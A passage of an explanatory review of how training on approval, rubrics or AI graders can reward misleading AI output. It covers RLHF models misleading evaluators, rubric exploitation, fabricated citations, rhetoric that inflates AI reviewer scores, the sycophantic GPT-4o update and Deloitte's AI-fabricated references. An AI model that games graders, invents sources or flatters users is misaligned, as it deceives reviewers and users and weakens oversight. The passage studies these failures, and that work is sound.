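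The most serious problem is that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage. They scored the model's argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. Chandna and colleagues point out that such a reward model can't check whether a quotation is genuine or an answer correct. It can only reward arguments that sound right. The task-specific reward model lacked the passage both when it was trained on human verdicts and when it scored the model in training. The general one lacked it when scoring.

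The model in training was also missing most of the passage, because the code cut the text off at 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and it judged about 88.6% of the shortened training passages insufficient. GPT-4o can be wrong about this, but it answered about 95% of the same questions correctly when given the full text. A model that can't find the answer can still earn more reward by guessing and inventing a persuasive argument, and always guessing the same letter doesn't lower its reward if the reward model can't check the answer.

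The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The model might therefore have written dense programs to fit the limit, or complicated ones to cover requirements it could not see, and evaluators would have found both hard to read. Chandna and colleagues think this could explain part of the programming result, but would be "somewhat surprised" if it explained most of it.

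They also object that the original paper never mentions that the passages were shortened or that the reward models weren't given them. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without a passage. But it also leaves the passage out of the inputs for the model in training, which saw at least the beginning of it, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

### The corrected experiment

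Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general proxy. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. The full passages were too long for Llama 2, so they used the newer Llama 3.1 8B instead. They also asked the model in training to reason before answering rather than afterwards, and instructed the reward model not to rely on unverified quotations.

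Chandna and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Proxy reward also rose, so the proxy and the target improved together in this run.

Because they had changed several things at once, they ran another version that kept the other changes but again had missing or shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full passages had helped. But they define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the proxy rises, and that no longer happened. This fits poorly with the claim in their summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text. The newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to stop the decline, though they did not test which. They take this as a sign that the original result is fragile, which seems fair.

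Chandna and colleagues' definition is also narrower than Wen and colleagues' claim that approval rose without a matching improvement in correctness. That can happen while accuracy stays flat. Only human judges could have settled whether the rerun models had become more misleading, and Chandna and colleagues did not recruit any.

The corrected experiment therefore leaves the false-approval rate unknown. Suppose it had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as before, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Out of every 100 answers, wrong answers would fall from 51 to 28, and wrong answers that people approved would fall from about 24 to about 20. The model would be more useful overall, but reviewers would miss a larger share of the remaining errors. If errors in a document can kill people, missing a larger share of them may matter more than the average improvement.

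Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in deployed systems that developers optimised on user feedback. But they are sceptical about the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF, where paid annotators supply the feedback, and think the problems in the code probably inflated it a good deal.

### The reply, and what survives

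Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong. They say they built the flawed reward models on purpose, to simulate flawed human supervision, and call the work a *model organism*, a small artificial example of a failure created to study it. They never instructed the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so. In their view, an exploitable reward does not make the resulting deception intentional, and the reward models' flaws differed enough from the human evaluators' flaws for the effect on people to count as unintended.

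They also defend the set-up as realistic. They write that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford long texts, although the leading laboratories may be able to. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real people with little time can't check a long source for every answer, and because earlier research had restricted judges similarly. Chandna and colleagues answer that judges in that earlier work had help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine or a second model arguing the other side. A reward model with neither the passage nor such help can't penalise an invented quotation.

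The reply is convincing about intention but less so about the paper's description of its method. The paper described its setup as a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with studies whose rewards were designed to be hackable. Few readers would have guessed that the reward model was not given the passage that the answers were about. The experiment is much better evidence about badly informed supervision than about RLHF in general.

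The human judgements still stand, although the faults in the training code change the explanation for them. Evaluators had the passages and could run the programs, and they approved many more of the trained models' wrong outputs. The programming result is the least weakened, because its proxy could detect some wrong programs and the faults in its training code were smaller. But it comes from only ten evaluators, and nobody in this dispute has rerun it with complete problem descriptions.

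The reward models in the faulty reading set-up had to judge an account without seeing what it described, like the head-office reviewer in the workshop example. This is common in document review. If a developer trained a model to write safety documents using scores from reviewers or graders who never inspect the system, the training would share this experiment's worst flaw, even if the code worked perfectly. The corrected run suggests that giving the scorer access to the evidence can make a large difference, at least when the evidence is text the scorer can read.

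### Reviewers with more time or knowledge

A safety reviewer may have weeks rather than minutes, and may know the equipment well. Wen and colleagues varied neither time nor skill, and they say later work should test the effect of evaluators' skill. The programmers in their study had more time than the evaluators in the other task and could run tests, and their false-approval rates were lower both before and after the model's training. But the programmers also had different training and judged a different kind of output, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

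More time would probably have helped in the reading task, since the full passage contained the answer. It may help less with a safety case whose author has left the fault out. Safety cases are also much longer, and their writers may be more capable than a 7-billion-parameter model. But a safety reviewer can ask for evidence or refuse to decide, whereas the evaluators had to judge each answer right or wrong. The false-approval rate for safety reviews therefore can't be estimated from this experiment.

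### Persuasion by current models

Current AI models can persuade people. The largest study here is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

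The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more persuasive than every group of humans they faced. They moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. They beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. In a separate test with real money, they raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity.

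The models seem to have won mainly by saying more, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People could hardly tell them apart. The share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

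The models' lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The opinion changes mostly faded, and the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up 5 to 10 months later. This is less reassuring for document review, because a reviewer may approve a document before the effect fades, and the approval may last for years.

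Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion on policies that have no agreed correct answer, so their results don't give a rate at which people approve wrong documents. The results also don't show that training on approval made the models persuasive, because the researchers instructed the models to persuade, using an information-heavy strategy that had worked well in earlier research, and did not compare versions with and without such training. Wen and colleagues compared the same model before and after training on approval, but they used small models and, in the reading task, a scorer that had no way to check the facts. A better test of the cause would repeat their comparison on a current model, give the scorer the evidence, and use human judges to measure false approvals.

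## Training experiments with rubrics and automated graders

Having people judge a model's outputs at every stage of training would be very expensive, so researchers often use a stronger AI model instead. They train on one grader's scores and look for the point where those scores begin to diverge from those of a second grader not used in training.

### When a higher reward means a worse answer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a model can optimise a proxy before the results get worse. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

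The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the distance from the starting model that developers penalise in RLHF. When they kept the best of $n$ drafts, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

and with reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

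Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ how strongly further optimisation cancels them.

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for someone choosing among $n$ drafts, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-(n-1)/n$. The gold score peaks at 1 when $d=2$, which takes about 150 drafts. It is about 0.75 with either 6 drafts or 22,000, so the winner among 22,000 would have a much higher proxy score but be no better than the winner among 6. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are invented, but Gao and colleagues chose the formula itself using data from up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

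In the earlier example with 16 drafts, noise made the winning draft's score misleading, but adding drafts still improved the winner's quality. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result and point out that this kind of noise can never make the gold score fall. The fall they observed must therefore have another cause, such as errors with a different distribution or another variant of Goodhart's law.

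Larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, led to better gold scores. Using a larger language model did not make overoptimisation noticeably worse. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization. The benefit of extra data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons.

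All the curves in the original experiment use the gold model's scores as the true measure of quality. A bad answer that the gold model scored highly would count as a good one, so the curves can't show how people's judgements, or the actual quality of the answers, would have changed.

### Training against a weak grader

A rubric breaks a general impression into separate questions, which might make a score harder to game. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical or science questions. For each subject, they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models graded its answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics.

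All the criteria in their data had positive weights, so the rubric reward is simply the weighted share of criteria that the grader credits. Suppose a rubric has four criteria with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. At one check, the grader credits only the criterion with weight 4, so the reward is 0.4. At the next check it credits all four, and the reward is 1.0. To find out how much of such a rise is unearned, Mahmoud and colleagues calculate an *exploitation rate*:

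$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the grader credits it now but did not at the previous check, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. In the example, the newly credited criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1. If the whole panel rejects the last two, the exploitation rate is $(2+1)/6$, or 50%. If one panel member accepts the criterion with weight 2, the rate drops to $1/6$, or 17%. The measure is deliberately cautious, because one member's acceptance is enough to keep a credit from counting as exploitation.

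| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A weak grader makes mistakes whatever the model writes, so the starting figures of 39% and 63% alone are not evidence of gaming. The increases are better evidence because they show that training moved the model towards answers that received more false credit. Medical runs with larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) started at a similar rate and also rose by about 25 points.

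Training with the weak grader in medicine still improved the answers overall, but part of the gain was later lost. The panel's reward rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by doctors, showed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The weak grader's scores kept rising until at or near the end of the run, so a developer watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop training.

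Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In every main run, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's reward, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

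In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine when it could see the criteria, about twice the best score reached by training with the weak grader when the criteria were hidden. Someone who asks a model for a safety document and pastes in the reviewer's checklist may therefore get a much higher mark without any training.

### How graders gave false credit

The four main runs produced 53,447 cases in which the grader gave credit that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues used other AI models to describe and sort them, and found three kinds of mistake:

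- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the draft satisfied only some of them. In the workshop, a grader might credit "names the control and explains why it is adequate" when the assessment only names the control.
- In 34.6%, the grader filled in something the draft had left unsaid. It might assume that someone tests the extractor every year because the assessment calls it the official control.
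- In 29.4%, the grader accepted something related but too general or simply different, such as a mention of masks where the criterion requires a filter that stops solvent vapour.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. Upgrading the grader therefore reduced false credits without eliminating any kind.

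### Good marks for worse answers

Even correct grading can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier models as judges to compare the medical model trained with the strong grader to the same model before training. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

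The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics were unbalanced. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors and other faults. During training, answers met more of the criteria for desired content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those for avoiding faults (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The largest gain came from safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. Answers also became almost three times as long.

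Rubrics can end up like this because an expert can list the facts that belong in a good answer but not every way an answer might be wrong or misleading.

The judges without rubrics still had instructions, and these favoured shorter answers. One or two false claims earned a 5 for factual correctness, while three or four earned a 3. An answer with ten claims, one of them false, would therefore score higher than an answer with thirty claims, three of them false, although both are wrong 10% of the time. The instructions also favoured a short, fully accurate answer over a long list with several errors. In the paper's analysis, answers that satisfied more of the content criteria had more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Some of the drop in factual correctness may therefore come from scoring answers by the number of false claims, rather than from the model becoming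 less reliable. Scoring this way is reasonable in medicine, where each false statement can do harm, but a reader who cared most about coverage might have preferred the trained model.

No human judge compared the answers before and after training. The panel's agreement with human graders on individual criteria doesn't show that experts would share its overall preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each set-up, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They also didn't change the balance of the rubrics and train again, which would test their explanation directly, so the link between unbalanced rubrics and worse answers is so far a correlation.

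### Research plans that experts preferred

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had people judge the results of an experiment on research plans. They used AI models to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria that a good plan for each goal should meet. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write plans, using a frozen copy of the original model as the grader. The grader could see the criteria, but the model writing the plans could not.

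For each of 100 research goals, three machine-learning experts from a group of 25 compared a plan the model wrote before training with one it wrote after training. They had up to 45 minutes for each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of judgements and gave its plans an average mark of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the plans written before training. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the earlier plan twice.

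The experts also thought that the trained model's plans met the requirements better and would produce better research. But they tended to find the untrained model's plans clearer and more feasible, preferring the trained model's plans in only 43.7% of judgements on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility. Training had made the plans more thorough but also more complicated.

Goel and colleagues took several precautions that may explain why their result looks better than Mahmoud and colleagues'. After early trials produced increasingly long plans, they penalised any plan over 750 words. The grader also checked each part of a plan for general faults, such as vagueness or unnecessary cost, and could credit a criterion only if it found none. Faults therefore affected the reward much more than they did with the medical rubrics.

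Goel and colleagues gave the experts plans from training step 100 because, after about 120 steps, the grader's marks kept rising while those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, began to diverge. Later plans contained more superfluous details, which may have inflated the grader's marks. The 70% result therefore describes a model from before the graders clearly diverged, and the experts did not judge plans from longer training.

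On cost and effort, the experts' opinion matched that of the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rather than the training grader's. The training grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less and less efficient. The experts then found the trained model's plans less feasible. But AI judges poorly predicted which plan experts would prefer in individual cases. The majority verdict of three frontier models had an agreement score of only 0.297 with the experts' verdict, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahmoud and colleagues relied on the same kind of AI verdict for their overall comparison, though for a different task.

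The experts' preference is also a reviewer score, because nobody carried out the plans. Wen and colleagues found that approval can rise without any improvement in correctness. Goel and colleagues' experts had more time and relevant knowledge, so their judgement is more believable, but only running the experiments could show whether the plans they preferred worked better.

### Whether training rewards fake citations

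Many rubrics for professional documents include a criterion for citing sources. A grader that doesn't look up the sources will credit an invented reference as readily as a real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) investigates whether rewarding citations in this way teaches models to fabricate them. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and methods before querying any model.

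Naboulsi tested twelve versions of open models, from three families and four stages of development, on 900 questions about American federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. Some questions called for well-known sources, some for obscure but real ones, and some for sources that did not exist. A *base* version has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it to imitate example answers, and after that to produce answers that score well on preferences or automatic checks.

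On questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Across all types of question, most of the increase came during the imitation stage. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high as for base models after imitation and 17 times as high after preference training. Imitation training has no reward to game, so models can't have learned to fabricate at that stage by gaming one, unless the example answers came from models that had already learned to do so.

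Asking for at least two academic citations raised the fabrication rate from 34.2% to 73.7% in models with further training and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, a gap of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes. The base models rarely cited anything, so their low rates are not evidence of honesty. When Naboulsi later added three models, the gap was still 41.5 points, although one of the three was a base model that fabricated more when asked for citations.

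Longer answers leave more room for citations, so another prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Among the trained models, fabrication was 28.4 points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked only for length, so length alone does not explain the effect of asking for sources.

Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would increase most on questions about obscure sources, where a real citation is hard to recall but an invented one looks just as good. This did not happen. The original test had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect it was designed for. The larger set of models raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction.

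Naboulsi also built a simple evaluator that scored answers only by the number and appearance of their citations. It rated answers from the final version of a model above those from its base version in about 86% of pairs, but this gap almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. A scorer like this would reward more citations whether or not the sources existed, but the study can't show that any developer used one to train these models.

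An AI judge with web search decided whether doubtful citations were real, and partway through the study it became more likely to call them fabricated. Naboulsi checked 150 verdicts by hand, without a second person to confirm the labels, and estimated that the automated process was right about 72% of the time. A later correction for one source of error raised the difference from 33.5 to 47.8 points, so its direction is more certain than its size.

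Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven". The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations they could not supply. To distinguish this from reward hacking, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards, such as one that credits every citation and one that credits only those the grader can verify.

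### How wording changes an AI reviewer's score

A writer can also raise a score by describing the same evidence more confidently, which is harder to check than an invented source. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 120 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. Two AI models rewrote each paper in several ways, with instructions to preserve its methods, results and meaning. Five AI graders then scored the originals and 4,080 rewrites on the conference's scale, where 6 or more counts as acceptable.

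Most of the rewrites changed one aspect of the writing in one of two directions. The average changes in score were:

| Aspect of the writing | More assertive or elaborate | More cautious or plain |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
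| Vocabulary and sentence structure | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The emphasis on evidence changed the probability of an acceptable score by 13 percentage points between the two versions. For novelty and breadth, caution lowered scores more than boldness raised them. Hosking and colleagues found that human raters similarly penalized caution.

Li and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, telling graders to require concrete evidence for high marks and not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. This prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make them less sensitive to wording. A developer who saw only the lower scores might wrongly conclude that the grader had become harder to game.

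Combining all six assertive changes did not reliably raise scores. Scores rose by 0.29 points with the standard prompt and 0.46 with the strict one when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but the gains were below 0.05 when GPT-5.5 did it. The grader Claude Sonnet 5 tended to give rewritten papers lower scores, whichever direction the rewrite took. Papers with low initial scores usually gained points and those with high initial scores usually lost them, but this may be partly chance, since each grader reviewed most versions only once.

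The rewriting models could change captions, tables and how results appeared. Automatic checks protected items such as references and code but could not confirm that every scientific claim kept its meaning, so some changes in score may reflect changes in substance. Li and colleagues did not test human reviewers or train a model against any of the graders. If a developer used one of these graders as a training proxy, a model could earn more reward by claiming more novelty for the same results.

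## AI-written documents in professional use

Professionals usually judge documents by whether they could use them in their jobs. A lawyer wants a memo to send to a client, and a sales manager wants a forecast to plan with. OpenAI recruited professionals to grade AI models' work for the GDPval benchmark.

### What professional graders preferred

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a human expert's finished version. The 220 tasks that OpenAI published took an expert nearly seven hours each on average.

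People in the same occupation scored each model by comparing its version with the human expert's. They had the request and the reference files but were not told which version was which, although some models had recognisable habits. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, and graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the expert's. The models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The graders' reasons are more useful here, because professionals probably still judge documents in much the same way.

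Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. Claude still came first overall, which suggests that good presentation can make up for some loss of accuracy. But the models' strengths also differed by file type, and different occupations tend to produce different types of files. GPT-5 did better on plain text, while Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides.

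The graders did care about content. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions, whereas GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues identified these reasons by sorting the graders' written justifications, which can include only the faults that graders noticed, and not, for example, a wrong figure they missed in a tidy spreadsheet. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text sounded assertive. GDPval's graders had more time and knew the work, but nobody measured how many errors they missed.

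Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 extra instructions, most of them about appearance. The model had to turn each page into an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and fix any problems before submitting. The stray black squares that had affected more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of this gain may have come from better content, since the instructions also told the model to check its work against the request.

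A higher win rate from better formatting is not necessarily gaming, because clients benefit from slides they can read. Researchers could test whether polish also hides mistakes by planting known errors in plain and polished versions of the same deliverables and counting how many the graders miss in each.

Win rates also don't distinguish between a dull report and a dangerous one when both lose. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the losing deliverables were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. If a model lost six comparisons in ten, roughly one in every 55 of its deliverables would be catastrophic. The true rate could be higher, because nobody checked the winning deliverables for serious errors that the first grader had missed.

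Checking takes up much of the time a model saves. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times as fast as the experts did, but an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review one, and would have to do the task from scratch if the result was not good enough. Including the time for review and rework, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that trying GPT-5 once made the work only 1.12 times as fast. A firm that wants to save more time therefore has a reason to check less carefully.

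### Two AI-produced studies that experts rejected

GDPval's tasks come with detailed instructions and call for a familiar kind of deliverable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested less well-defined work. It took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question and write its own paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

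An AI agent wrote one paper on how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and another on how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent handled the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments, but the experts gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

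These reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Viet Nguyen, who graded the data paper, saw that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could work. He also recognised how much of the paper's work earlier researchers had already done. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, found the choice of experiments bizarre and thought the agent had made some choices after seeing the results.

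Their knowledge of the subject was less decisive than it might seem, because the agent's own AI reviewer had found many of the same faults:

| Paper | Human expert's criticism | AI reviewer's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The five main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | A key measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of wordiness |
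| Data | A few failed attempts cannot rule out every method | Failure with six hand-designed statistics does not rule out an advantage |
| Data | The work repeats earlier research | The method is off the shelf and mostly confirms what people expected |

The experts added a sense of which faults were fatal. The AI reviewer listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as equally important. The AI reviewer also mostly returned a "Weak Reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. When a review criticised a study's design, the agent usually narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. Both papers' final reports cited favourable verdicts from the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools.

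As with the safety officer's rewriting, the text changed while the underlying problem remained, but here the caveats were true and made the weaknesses easier to see. Kirgis and colleagues examined the agent's code and its calls to the model, and found no significant reward hacking. The agent had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand, 7 had expected it instead to cherry-pick results or keep trying analyses until one worked. Some collaborators thought that settling too early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking. It seems better described as poor research, since the agent hid nothing in the papers and never persuaded the AI reviewer.

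The experts knew that AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. Two papers are a small sample, although a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes on the data question. A fairer test would have the experts grade an AI attempt and a human team's six-day attempt without knowing which was which. Given these limits and the difference in tasks, the contrast with GDPval can't show that deeper expertise produces harsher verdicts. The two papers do show that an AI agent can do competent engineering and still draw conclusions that its evidence does not support.

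### The GPT-4o update that users liked

The reviewers in both studies knew the work they were judging. ChatGPT users also rate its replies, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they often don't know the answers to the questions they asked. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on these ratings, and withdrew the update within days.

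OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable replies.

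Before the release, the small group of users who tried OpenAI's new model seemed to like it, and automatic evaluations found no problems, though none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users usually give a thumbs-up before they have had time to act on the advice. OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This helps explain how a model could get more approval while giving worse advice.

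This case is the closest in this section to specification gaming in training. If OpenAI is right about the cause, the model learned to please people because that earned more reward. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also published no figures for how often the model's advice was wrong before and after the update. Training the same model with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, then testing both versions for sycophancy and accuracy, would show how much the ratings contributed.

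OpenAI has an interest in how people see this failure, but its account is more believable because it admits overriding its own testers' concerns. The company has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine whether the system behind its welfare compliance rules was working as intended. The department published the report in July 2025. It cost A$440,000, or about US$290,000 (Newsday, 2025).

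Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who specialises in health and welfare law, noticed errors in the references and alerted the media. On 22 August, a journalist sent a list of the errors to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which released the correspondence under freedom-of-information law. Deloitte had cited two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford on six pages, but she confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared to be invented. Deloitte had given the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and used it to support a point about software design, although its argument was about conditions on welfare.

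The report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). BusinessNow.mt, citing the *Australian Financial Review*, reports more than a dozen fake references.

Rudge's knowledge of the field probably helped him spot the errors, but anyone at the department could have confirmed them by searching for the books in a library catalogue. The department had accepted and published the report without discovering that the books did not exist.

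Deloitte's staff apologised at once, but told the employment department that the errors were poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September, Deloitte told the finance department that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department replied that nobody had told it about this cause. It had agreed to AI tools only for analysing computer code. It asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract price, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

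At the end of September, Deloitte supplied a corrected report and insisted that its findings and recommendations had not changed. Its letter listed a new disclosure about the AI tool for analysing code, but none about the two uses that had probably caused the errors. If Deloitte could correct the references without changing any conclusion, some of those references may have done little more than make the argument look supported.

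AI's role is better documented here than in the Delve case. Deloitte's explanation suggests error followed by neglect, since nobody checked what the tools had produced. That explanation also fits Naboulsi's finding that asking trained models for citations makes them fabricate more. An investigator would need the prompts and earlier drafts to establish whether anyone was padding the report to make it look authoritative. Writing the claims first and then asking a model to find references for them would be closer to gaming.

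Readers of the corrected report can trust that the cited books exist, but they have no new evidence on the more important question of whether the compliance system treats welfare recipients as the rules require. Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review of the errors, and the letters describe corrections to the documents rather than a new test of the system.

### Outside reviews of safety documents

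Reviewers cannot check a safety claim just by looking it up. AI companies now write risk reports about their own models, and some ask outsiders to review the argument. One such reviewer is METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that two of its Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic showed the reviewers both the redacted and full drafts. The reviewers thought the process was a step towards rigorous scrutiny, but conceded that their methods at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

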